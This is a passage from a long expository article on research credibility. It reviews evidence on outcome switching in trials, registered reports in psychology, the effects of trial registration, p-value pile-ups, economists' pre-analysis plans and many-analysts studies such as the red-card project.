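The Danish trials split almost evenly. Chan and colleagues suggest several reasons why this may understate the bias. For example, a researcher might drop a significant outcome because it favoured the rival treatment, or regard a p-value of 0.06 as good enough to feature. They found clearer bias in how fully articles reported each outcome. A typical article would give complete data for 71% of significant efficacy outcomes but only 50% of nonsignificant ones, and the gap was wider for harms. Researchers surveyed for *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* said they had left out efficacy outcomes because space was limited or because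 the outcomes lacked clinical importance or statistical significance.

The most recent study in the table, published in the *BMJ*, audited cohort studies, in which researchers compare patients who received different treatments without assigning them at random. It included studies that researchers had registered between 2014 and 2016, within a month of the start. Only 24% of the registry entries fully defined the primary outcome, and only two of the 60 studies with a switch explained it. Of the 57 switches whose direction the auditors could judge, 77% favoured significant results.

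If outcomes had been switched at random, about half the changes would have favoured significance, well below the 77% observed. This holds even if large studies produce mostly significant results. Most newly chosen outcomes would then be significant, but so would most demoted ones, and demoting a significant outcome counts in the other direction. The two kinds of change were about equally common in these studies, with 27 cases of new or promoted outcomes and 32 of demoted ones.

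Cohort studies may be worse than trials in this respect because they usually have no blinding. The researchers can see from the start who received which treatment, so they can't offer the PATHWAY-2 team's defence. Trials can be just as lopsided, as the 19 out of 23 in Mathieu and colleagues' audit shows, but that sample is small and covers only half of the trials with discrepancies.

When researchers leave a planned outcome out of an article altogether, auditors usually can't find out whether it was significant. In a 2015 review cited by Goldacre and colleagues, eight audits had checked whether switches favoured significant results. Switches did so in half the trials, and the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate because so many of the omitted results were unavailable. Chan and colleagues asked the Danish researchers about their unreported outcomes, and only 11 said whether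 these had been significant.

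## 2013 to 2021: psychology journals review studies before the results exist

An auditor can catch a switched outcome only after a journal has published the article. In 2013 the editors of one journal began to accept studies before the authors had collected any data, so that publication wouldn't depend on getting a good result. Two articles from 2011 had helped convince psychologists that their usual methods were unreliable.

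One was by Daryl Bem, who reported nine experiments in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* that seemed to show precognition, the ability to sense events before they happen. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, recount that critics faulted Bem for lacking a detailed analysis plan, reporting data selectively and presenting afterthoughts as planned analyses. Other researchers repeated his work and failed to get the same results. According to the blog Replication Index, social pressure led the journal to publish a large failed replication as well. Some commentators made the more worrying point that much ordinary psychology had the same faults, and that methods able to produce evidence for precognition could produce evidence for almost anything.

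### Four liberties

The other article was *False-positive psychology* (2011), by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn. They simulated experiments on a treatment that does nothing and counted how often a researcher who took some common liberties would find a significant effect. Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, reran the simulations with 15,000 experiments for each row below and got the same rates. They also simulated much larger groups and pairs of experiments.

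| What the researcher may do | False positives, 20 people per group | False positives, 200 per group | Two small experiments with matching false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Add half as many people again if the first test fails | 7.7% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| Adjust for a trait such as sex, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.5% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
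| Run three versions of the treatment and drop one, or none | 12.8% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Outcomes and extra people | 14.8% | 15.1% | 0.6% |
| Outcomes, extra people and the trait | 31.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| All four | 60.8% | 60.1% | 5.7% |

Any one of these liberties raises the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%. Using all four raises it to 61%, so a researcher is more likely to find an effect of a useless treatment than not. The rate rises this much because the choices combine. Three outcome measures, four tests involving the trait and four sets of conditions make 48 possible tests, and adding participants allows each to be run again. The rate would be even higher if many of these tests did not overlap.

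Wegener and colleagues think people have drawn too bleak a conclusion from these numbers. Psychology articles often report several experiments, and readers can see whether the measures, covariates and conditions stay the same from one to the next. If they do, and the effects must point in the same direction, two experiments on a useless treatment both succeed less than 6% of the time, even when the researchers take all four liberties. That is a good reason to trust an article that repeats one procedure, as long as it reports every experiment. In the same simulations, a team that ran ten experiments and took all four liberties got at least three matching successes about 23% of the time, and it could have left the others out of its article.

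### How a registered report works

Chris Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University, had a personal reason to dislike how journals choose articles. In 1999 a journal rejected his first paper, and he recalls in *A vaccine against bias* that one reviewer called the methods "solid" but the findings "not very important". In 2012 he joined the editorial board of *Cortex*, a leading neuropsychology journal. He suggested that it review studies before researchers collected their data, and *Cortex* introduced this format, the registered report, in 2013.

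Suppose a team wants to find out whether an afternoon nap improves memory. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. At stage 1, the team submits its introduction, methods and analysis plan, including the number of participants and the memory test that will decide the question. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the study can answer it, and they can ask for changes while the team can still make them. The introduction is then fixed, so the team can't rewrite it later to predict whatever happened.
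2. If the editor approves the plan, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, which is a promise to publish the finished article whatever the results. Editors can no longer favour exciting findings, and the team no longer needs a significant result to get published.
3. The team collects and analyses the data as agreed. It can make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval, so it has little room for p-hacking.
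4. At stage 2, the team adds its results and discussion. Reviewers check that it followed the protocol and that the evidence supports its conclusions, but they can't reject the article because naps made no difference. The team may add unplanned analyses, but it can't base its main conclusions on them.

A team disappointed by its results could still abandon the study. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) explains that journals counter this by publishing the abstract of any study its authors withdraw.

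Preregistration without review takes much less work, but few if any journals ask anyone to compare the plan with the article. In a registered report that comparison is part of the reviewers' job, and *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that they can spot departures more easily because they reviewed the plan. They very rarely reject anything at that point, though. *Misaligned incentives in mental health research* reports that *Cortex* rejected 10% of registered reports at stage 1 and none at stage 2, compared with about 90% of ordinary articles. The rejection rate alone can't show whether authors keep to their plans or reviewers forgive them when they don't.

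*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that editors could send reviewers a finished study without its results, instead of a plan. This would stop editors from favouring positive findings, but it would not prevent outcome switching, because the nap team would already know which memory test had worked when it wrote the methods section.

### Parapsychologists tried it first

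The idea was almost forty years old when *Cortex* adopted it. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that experimenters write their manuscript in advance, complete except for the data and interpretation, and begin the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish it. He and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, and from 1976 to 1992 every issue carried a statement of this policy. Several psychologists had made similar proposals, one as early as 1966, but the psychology journals of the time didn't adopt them.

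Not every author used the advance route, so Wiseman and colleagues could compare 25 articles that the journal had accepted in advance with 35 that it had not. Two of the researchers coded the articles without knowing which group each belonged to. Only 11 of the 131 tests (8.4%) in the articles accepted in advance were significant, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the others. Differences in topic or publication date did not explain the gap.

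Parapsychology is unusually useful for this comparison because, if psychic powers don't exist, every significant result is a false positive, and about 5% of honest tests should produce one. The rate for articles accepted in advance is consistent with that (its confidence interval is 4% to 17%), while the rate for the others is more than five times the expected rate. The evidence is still circumstantial, because authors chose which route to take and, as far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the journal didn't keep the original plans, so nobody can check whether authors followed them.

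### 96% against 44%

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) made the best-known comparison in mainstream psychology in *An Excess of Positive Results*, using the 71 registered reports published in the field by November 2018 and a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. According to an earlier abstract on the project, *Positive result rates in psychology*, the team found the ordinary articles by searching psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 for variations on the phrase "test the hypothesis". They then recorded whether the results at least partly supported the first hypothesis mentioned in each article.

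The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Several things besides the format could have contributed to the gap.

Many registered reports are replications, which repeat an earlier study to see whether its result holds up. Nosek and Lakens introduced a journal issue of such replications in *Registered Reports*. Obels, Lakens and colleagues (2020) examined 62 registered reports in *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*, and about half were replications. Replications often fail to reproduce the earlier result. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had reported significant results, and got significant results in only 36% of its replications.

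If half of the 71 registered reports were replications and 36% of those succeeded, the other half must have succeeded about 52% of the time, which is still far below 96%. Replications therefore explain only some of the gap. Even that part is linked to false positives in the original articles, which are one reason replications fail.

Researchers might also save registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, since a promise to publish is most useful when the result is uncertain. This could explain a low figure for registered reports, but it can't explain 96% for ordinary articles. If a share π of the hypotheses that researchers test is true, the share of tests that find an effect is π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, this share would equal the average power of their studies, and an average power of 96% would be extraordinary. *Cortex*, which sets a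 demanding standard for registered reports, asks for 90% power with a significance threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.05. Studies that met that standard would support 44% of their hypotheses if a little under half were true, which seems believable. Counting partial support as support makes the argument less exact, because an article that tests one hypothesis in several ways has several chances to succeed.

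The rate was lower than 96% in sports science, where *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that results supported 55.5% of the hypotheses in 1,206 articles, although only about a tenth of the articles in the journals it covered were preregistered.

Early adopters of the format were probably also more worried about false positives than their colleagues, and might have reported more null results in any format. Comparing published articles can't rule this out. Nosek and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*, proposed an experiment to measure the effect of the format itself.

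Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce "publication bias and/or Type I error inflation". Counting published articles can't show how much each contributes. Suppose psychologists run 1,000 studies and 440 of them honestly support the hypothesis. For publication bias alone to raise the share of supportive results to 96% of published studies, journals could publish only 18 of the 560 failures. If researchers instead published everything but reworked their analyses, they would have to turn 520 of the 560 failures into successes. Neither explanation is believable alone, so both practices are probably common.

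Psychology has little that compares with the FDA files that let De Vries and colleagues separate outcome switching from non-publication in antidepressant trials. One exception is a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists and makes the plans and data public. According to *A manifesto for reproducible science*, a study of its experiments found that about 40% of the published articles omitted at least one experimental condition and about 70% omitted at least one outcome measure. The omitted outcomes were much more likely to be negative than the reported ones. These omissions from published articles are outcome switching or something close to it.

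### Whether the studies are better

In 2021 Soderberg and colleagues tested whether registered reports have a low rate of positive results simply because they are bad studies that miss real effects. They asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes the design. The reviewers scored each article on 19 criteria, eight of them before they knew the results. They rated registered reports much higher on the rigour of the methods and analysis and on overall quality. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and ordinary articles didn't score higher on any criterion.

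The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes its study as observational, although the center promotes the format and had an incentive to make a stronger claim. Soderberg and colleagues did reduce the problem of self-selection, because half of their comparisons paired articles by the same lead authors or from the same journal.

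Obels and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether someone else could get the same numbers from the same data. Of their 62 registered reports, 36 came with both data and code, and the team reproduced the main results of 21, or 58% of the articles they could test and 34% of the total. In most of the failures, part of the code was missing or it produced errors.

In a 2021 talk, Chambers claimed that registered reports are more reproducible than ordinary articles. The claim is plausible, since another team could reproduce only 11 of 35 articles from the journal *Cognition* without the original authors' help. But none of these studies compared the two formats directly, and the teams used different standards. Obels and colleagues hadn't preregistered their own study. Two people judged each article, and at first they agreed on whether the results were reproducible only a little over half the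 time. The team then settled on a definition that required only the main results to match and allowed small repairs to the code. They report all this openly, but they chose their scoring rule after seeing the first scores.

In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff, O'Mahony (2023) made a larger comparison, matching each of 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary articles. The registered reports again supported fewer hypotheses, and they shared data and materials more often. She also checked 12 articles of each type for HARKing and found signs of it only in the ordinary ones, but these samples are too small to settle much. She concludes that the format seems to be working as intended but that its causal effect remains unproven.

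She found that articles with more positive findings were cited more in both formats. This suggests a limit to what journals can do. They can promise to publish null results, but they can't make other researchers interested in them, and citations help people get jobs.

### Who uses the format

Journals had published 118 registered reports by June 2018, according to Obels and colleagues. Chambers (2020) put the total at about 300 and the number of journals offering the format at 215, an average of fewer than two reports per journal. His 2021 talk put the number of journals at more than 300, and Binney and colleagues gave the same figure in 2025, so growth in the number of journals may have slowed. Fields that use the format now include cancer research, ecology, political science, economics, chemistry and physics.

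Many journals therefore offer the format without using it much, and even at *Cortex* the 62 registered reports accepted between 2018 and 2022 made up only about 10% of accepted research articles. Only one of the 62 studied people with a neuropsychological condition, compared with nearly half of the journal's ordinary articles. Binney and colleagues attribute this to practical demands. A two-group study that needs 260 participants for 80% power at the usual significance threshold would need about 430 to meet the *Cortex* standard. Recruiting that many people with a rare type of brain injury may be impossible, and an ethics committee may refuse to let researchers burden so many patients. If reviewers ask for a different design, the team has to go back to the committee.

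Peer Community In Registered Reports, a non-profit platform that reviews studies independently of journals, has responded with a more flexible version. It grades studies from level 6, where no data exist before acceptance, down to level 1, where the authors have already seen the key variables but haven't run their planned analyses. Authors at the lowest levels have to accept extra safeguards, such as a much stricter significance threshold. Reviewers still don't know the results, so the format still protects against publication bias. Its protection against p-hacking weakens as the level drops, and at level 1 it depends largely on authors being honest about what they have looked at.

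Software engineers have taken up the idea more recently. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) offers them a standard form but warns that registered reports take more effort, that few journals accept them, and that they don't suit every kind of research. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) proposes replacing the papers at the field's main conference. Researchers would publish a plan, and any team could carry it out, including the one that wrote it. Conflicting results from different teams would count as information about how robust a finding is. The paper doesn't settle whether the original team should have a guaranteed place for its results, but it concedes that nobody would submit a plan without the promise of some official publication.

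## 2015 to 2024: whether registration changed the results that trials report

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, described a fall in positive results in medicine that coincided with the arrival of trial registration. The fall was almost as large as the gap between ordinary psychology articles and registered reports. They examined every drug or dietary supplement trial that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012, that cost more than $500,000 a year, and that had heart disease, a risk factor for it, or death as its primary outcome. They found 55 such trials and recalculated each result with the same two-sided 5% test.

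| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 (30 trials) | Published in 2000 or later (25 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

A gap this wide would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0005). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers used to measure many things and feature whichever came out best, and that registration stopped them. They point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If all 12 teams had presented that measure as their primary outcome, about half of the later trials would have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

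That calculation shows that outcome switching could have produced the earlier results, but not that it did, because it assumes that every team with a favourable secondary result would have switched to it. Registration in these trials also fell short of the journal editors' rule. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Their teams registered after starting their trials but before publishing, so registration could have changed how they reported the trials but not how they designed them.

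### What else changed around 2000

Every registered trial in the sample is also recent, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin considered most of the alternative explanations.

| Rival explanation | What Kaplan and Irvin found | Could it explain the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with other effective drugs | 60% of earlier and 64% of later trials used a placebo | No |
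| Industry withdrew its support | 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or free drugs | Unlikely, since industry support usually goes with positive results |
| Journals used to reject null results | 88% of the trials they looked for had been published | In small part |
| Newer drugs were weaker | Nearly all the treatments had already been studied, and all had FDA approval | Not tested directly |
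| The institute took more control | It was directly involved in nearly 80% of later trials, while researchers initiated most earlier ones | Possibly |
| Other reporting reforms | The share of articles naming a primary outcome rose from 77% to 100%, and the share with a diagram of patient numbers from 17% to 56% | Possibly |
| Standard care improved | No data, but they accept the possibility | Possibly |

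Kaplan and Irvin dismiss publication bias as the cause of the decline because it inflates the number of positive results. This argument is incomplete, since a bias that was strong before 2000 and weak afterwards would also produce a decline. But their search found only ten unpublished trials, and even if all ten were early failures, 17 of 40 early trials (43%) would have shown a benefit.

Better standard care is the most serious alternative to registration as an explanation for the later trials' results. Suppose 10% of patients on placebo die during a trial and a drug cuts the risk by a fifth, to 8%. A trial with 3,200 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting this. If better care halves both death rates, the same trial has only about a 49% chance, although the drug still cuts the risk by a fifth. The later trials' estimates clustered around no difference, and they would still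 have leaned in the drugs' favour if a lower chance of detection were the whole explanation. But better care can also remove the benefit itself. For example, a new clot-preventing drug adds little for patients who already take one.

Kaplan and Irvin did not examine whether the later trials had primary outcomes that were harder to improve. In 16 of the 30 earlier trials, the primary outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, and in the other 14 it was death or illness. Only 4 of the 25 later trials used a measurement. Drugs change measurements more easily than they prevent deaths, so this shift should have lowered the success rate. It explains little of the fall, however, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted deaths or illness, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

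Many of the later trials were also related. Ten came from just four grants, and five tested oestrogen, so one mistaken idea about hormones accounts for several of the failures. Even without those five, only 2 of the other 20 later trials succeeded.

Total deaths provide a partial check, because Kaplan and Irvin recorded them whether or not they were the primary outcome. Five earlier trials reduced total deaths and at most one later trial did, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). Kaplan and Irvin also pooled the trials in each group and found no overall effect on deaths in either. So there is no good evidence that the earlier drugs saved more lives, although many of the early trials were too small to tell.

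Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call the relationship causal, but the headline of Mayor's *BMJ* news story, *Transparency rules lead to large fall in positive trial results, analysis finds*, presents it as causal.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

Comparing trials from the same period avoids confounding by changes over time. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) collected 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012, in any field of medicine. A trial counted as positive if at least one primary outcome was significant. Of the 529 unregistered trials, 60.9% were positive, compared with 52.1% of the 593 registered ones. After adjusting for size, funding and several design features, they estimated that registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive, with a confidence interval from 2%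 to 22%.

They concluded that there was little evidence of a difference, which understates a result that just reached significance. But there is good reason to doubt that registration caused the difference. Trials registered late, more than a month after they began, differed from unregistered trials by almost as much as trials registered on time (12% and 13%). Registration can't restrain researchers who already know their results. Some late registrations did come before the results were known, so they may have had some effect, but the similarity suggests that the kind of team that registers a trial matters more than the registration.

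Teams that register their trials differ from teams that don't. In Odutayo and colleagues' sample, a typical registered trial had 105 participants, compared with 66 in a typical unregistered trial, and reports of the registered trials more often described how patients were randomised and blinded. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* compared trials in gastroenterology journals and found that registered and unregistered trials also differed in location, funding and journal rank.

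Odutayo and colleagues also coded the primary outcome that the article named, so a trial that registered one outcome and reported a positive result on another still counted as a registered trial with a positive result. This makes registration look less effective than it would be if someone enforced the registered outcomes.

A stricter comparison is between trials of the same treatment. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) took 67 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, from Cochrane Collaboration reviews. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the trials registered on time with the rest. The rest showed larger benefits, with odds ratios for a bad outcome typically 0.81 times those of the trials registered on time. If the trials registered on time found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad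 outcome by 20%, the others would typically find a cut of about 35%.

That would be a large exaggeration, but the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.02, so the data are also consistent with no difference. Only 32 of the meta-analyses contained both kinds of trial. Trials registered on time were also much larger, with a median of 242 participants against 87 for unregistered trials, and small trials often report bigger effects for reasons unrelated to registration.

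Studies of single fields disagree. According to Dechartres and colleagues, registered cardiology trials were less likely to be positive than unregistered ones. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) found no difference between registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs in how often the conclusions favoured the drug. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found almost no difference in acupuncture, where 52.7% of registered trials and 55.9% of unregistered ones had a significant primary outcome. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found that trials of exercise after knee replacement reported smaller effects if they were registered in advance. Those trials also had a lower risk of bias in other respects, so the smaller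 effects could be due to better methods.

### Reading a pile-up of p-values

Another approach looks for traces of p-hacking in the p-values themselves. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Botella and Suero, 2020) explains that if a treatment does nothing, every p-value is equally likely. Out of 1,000 honest tests of such a treatment, about 10 will fall between 0.04 and 0.05 and about 10 between 0.05 and 0.06. If the treatment works, small p-values are more common, but the number of results still falls gradually as p-values rise. A sudden drop just past 0.05 therefore suggests that people have been choosing which results to report.

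Researchers usually convert p-values to z-scores, which measure how many standard errors a result lies from zero. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values correspond to larger z-scores, so a pile-up of barely significant results appears just above 1.96.

The method detects only some kinds of outcome switching. In the earlier example of 1,000 trials of useless drugs, each trial has five independent outcomes, and the team reports only one.

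| What each team reports | p from 0.04 to 0.05 | p from 0.05 to 0.06 | All p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planned outcome | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| The outcome with the smallest p-value | 42 | 40 | 226 |
| The planned outcome, unless it fails and another is significant | 45 | 8 | 226 |

Teams that always pick their best outcome produce 226 false positives, the same number as teams that switch outcomes only when necessary. Only the second approach creates a very obvious pile-up in the distribution of results. A smooth distribution is therefore weak evidence that researchers reported what they planned.

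A pile-up at the significance threshold can also appear without any p-hacking, because journals may reject non-significant results or companies may not post them. Rounding can also cause one. When an article gives an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the z-score comes out as exactly 2, whatever the unrounded figures were. One company, Colgate-Palmolive, entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results on ClinicalTrials.gov, presumably meaning "0.05 or less". Including those results would have created a large spike at the threshold.

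*Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* notes an excess of p-values just below 0.05 in medical journals. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (2015), Head, Holman and colleagues used software to extract p-values from articles in many sciences. They judged p-hacking to be common but weak compared with the real effects that researchers were measuring.

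### Drug trials by sponsor and phase

Registries contain results that no editor has selected. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, studied primary outcomes posted on ClinicalTrials.gov for phase II trials, which test a drug on a fairly small group, and phase III trials, the larger ones on which approval mainly depends. They found no spike in results just above a z-score of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. But they found a jump at the threshold in phase III trials run by smaller drug companies, where significant results were more common than the results just short of significance would predict. The jump for the ten largest companies was smaller and could be due to chance, and universities and government agencies had none. No group had a jump in secondary outcomes, on which less money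 depends.

They also found that in trials sponsored by companies, 45.7% of phase II results and 70.6% of phase III results were significant, while for universities and government agencies both figures were about 35%. Companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, which can explain their increase without any tampering. If a company tests ten drugs in phase II and takes only the four that succeed into phase III, its success rate will rise.

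To measure this, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with the phase III trials that followed them, estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the early result, and used that to predict the phase III results. Dropping weak drugs explained a little more than half of the increase. For the ten largest companies it explained nearly all of it, and the remaining 3.4 percentage points could be due to chance. Some of the increase at smaller companies remained unexplained, perhaps because they have more to gain from a favourable result and less reputation to lose. Part of it could also arise legitimately, because phase III trials are larger and a drug that works should produce smaller p-values in them.

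Every trial in that database was registered at some point, so it is more useful to compare trials registered on time with trials registered late. The preprint *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) compared 3,604 drug trials registered by the day they started with 1,206 registered afterwards. Among the late trials, results just past the significance threshold were 54% more common than results just short of it. This jump came mainly from trials registered with a long delay, and there was no such jump among trials registered on time.

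The difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor and adjusted for blinding, independent monitoring and other signs of careful work. This is the best evidence that registration on time goes with more honest reporting of trials. But a sponsor that registers late may already know the results when it decides whether to register. If sponsors register successful trials late and leave failed ones unregistered, the late group will contain too many successes even if nobody p-hacked. In that case registration on time would still be valuable, but for stopping failed trials from disappearing rather than for keeping analysts to a plan.

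Most trials are also missing from the analysis. Of the trials Decker and Ottaviani could have used, 43.5% had posted results and 9.5% had posted an exact p-value. Those trials were larger and better designed than the rest, so the analysis probably makes the whole field look more honest than it is.

Two other studies that Decker and Ottaviani cite reached different conclusions about the effect of registration. Fang, Gordon and Humphreys found no change in the p-values near the threshold after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom found that registration reduced the tendency of trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to favour their sponsor's drug.

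### Economists compare registrations with full plans

Economists run randomised trials of interventions such as cash grants and school programmes, and the American Economic Association opened a registry for them in 2013. Researchers enter the primary outcomes and the method of randomisation when they register, but attaching a pre-analysis plan is optional. This makes it possible to compare researchers who only registered with those who also wrote a plan, which is difficult to do in medicine.

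Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024). They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias, but found less of both when researchers had attached a pre-analysis plan. The 2022 working paper, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, covers 314 articles published from 2018 to 2021. Two members of the team separately picked out the results that addressed each article's main questions, ignoring checks and control variables. The team wrote its own analysis plan after collecting the statistics but before recording which trials were preregistered.

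Their main method was a caliper test, which measures what share of the results in a narrow band around the threshold are significant. If results in a group of trials have been nudged past the threshold, too many of the z-scores between 1.46 and 2.46 will fall in the upper half of that band. In a band of 0.2 on each side, about 40% of honest results would be significant if the treatments did nothing, and about 54% if each study had 80% power, so comparing groups is more informative than checking whether the share is half.

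The share of significant results was 1.8 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in other trials, a difference well within chance. The margin of error was about 5 points in each direction, so a modest benefit remains possible. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal and the authors' characteristics, the share was about 11 to 14 points lower in preregistered trials with an analysis plan than in those without one. Before adjustment, the difference was 6 points, which could be chance.

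They also used the shape of the distribution to estimate how many times as likely a significant result was to be published as a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

| Trials | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

Trials registered without a plan look worse than unregistered trials, at 2.09 against 1.67, though the two groups should look similar if plans have an effect and registration has none. The difference may be due to chance, but it would also appear if registration sorted researchers into more and less careful groups without changing their behaviour. Part of the gap between trials registered without a plan (2.09) and trials with one (1.38) may therefore reflect who chose to write a plan. The gap between unregistered trials and trials with a plan is smaller,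 from 1.67 to 1.38.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that registration was not random. The share of results from registered trials ranged from over 60% in the *American Economic Review* to under 5% in *Econometrica*, and it was lower for single authors and for teams with more women. Brodeur and colleagues could adjust for these differences, but not for how careful a team was or how sure it was of its design. A team that expects a clear answer loses little by committing to a plan. Editors may also be more willing to publish a null result from a team with a plan, which would be a benefit of planning but would not change how researchers analyse their data.

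Their definitions were also loose. A trial counted as preregistered if the researchers had registered it before it ended, a much later deadline than the medical editors set. Only 29 of the 314 articles met a standard close to the medical one, and their results still bunched just past the significance threshold. A plan counted as complete if the researchers had attached any such document, whatever it said, which probably makes the benefit of a detailed plan look smaller than it is.

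The trials had little p-hacking for a plan to prevent. The ratio for all the trials together was 1.65, compared with 4.72 in an earlier study of articles that used instrumental variables, a method for estimating effects without an experiment. Researchers have fewer choices in randomised trials, so plans might do more good in other kinds of studies, though they might also be harder to write for those studies because the data often exist before the study begins.

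### How large the effect could be

Nobody has assigned trials at random to be registered or not. Decker and Ottaviani consider such an experiment infeasible, and they say the authorities enforce the registration laws too poorly to create a natural experiment. Researchers can therefore only put bounds on the size of registration's effect.

The 49-point fall in the heart trials is too large to be the effect of preventing outcome switching alone. In the 2009 audit of 147 heart, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials, switches that favoured significance outnumbered those that worked against it by 15, a net gain of 10 points, or about 20 if the switches that the auditors couldn't classify went the same way. In the older Danish trials, which were not publicly registered, the net gain was about 2 points. Preventing every switch would lower the share of positive trials by perhaps 2 to 20 points,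 and probably by less, because not every switch turns a failed trial into a successful one.

Registration doesn't prevent every switch. *Prevalence of prospective registration and primary outcome discrepancies* found that only about half of a sample of trials published in 2024 had been registered in advance, and about a third of the registered trials had still changed a primary outcome. The 9-point difference that Odutayo and colleagues found is therefore a more believable upper estimate of registration's effect in medicine than the fall in the heart trials, and the true effect could be close to zero.

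Full analysis plans seem to do more than registration alone, but the drop of 11 to 14 percentage points in economics applies only to results near the significance threshold, which are about a quarter of all the results that economists reported. If the plans caused the entire difference, they kept about three in every 100 reported results from being nudged into significance.

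## 2015 to 2026: giving the same data to many analysts

A plan fixed in advance stops researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result. But another, equally honest team might have planned a different analysis of the same data and reached a different answer. Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible choices in collecting, cleaning, analysing and reporting data that could each change the result. Audits and clusters of p-values reveal it only when someone has exploited it. In a many-analysts study, the organisers measure it directly by giving independent teams the same data and question, letting each team analyse the data as it thinks best, and comparing the answers.

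When several teams analyse the same data, any difference between their results must come from what they did with it. Two trials of the same drug, by contrast, may disagree because one happened to enrol healthier patients. Standard errors and confidence intervals allow only for such chance differences in who is enrolled. According to Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, earlier many-analysts studies suggest that analysts' choices can change an estimate by more than those chance differences do.

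### Red cards, brain scans and welfare

The first such project asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Silberzahn and Uhlmann described it in *Nature* in 2015, and Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) published the full results in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. The data covered about 2,000 players in four European men's leagues and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two raters judged each player's skin tone from photographs.

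Twenty-nine teams, totalling 61 analysts, each chose a statistical method and covariates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, each team then commented on the other teams' methods without seeing their results, and could revise its own analysis before an internal peer review. This process gave the teams more chances to converge than most researchers get.

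The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.

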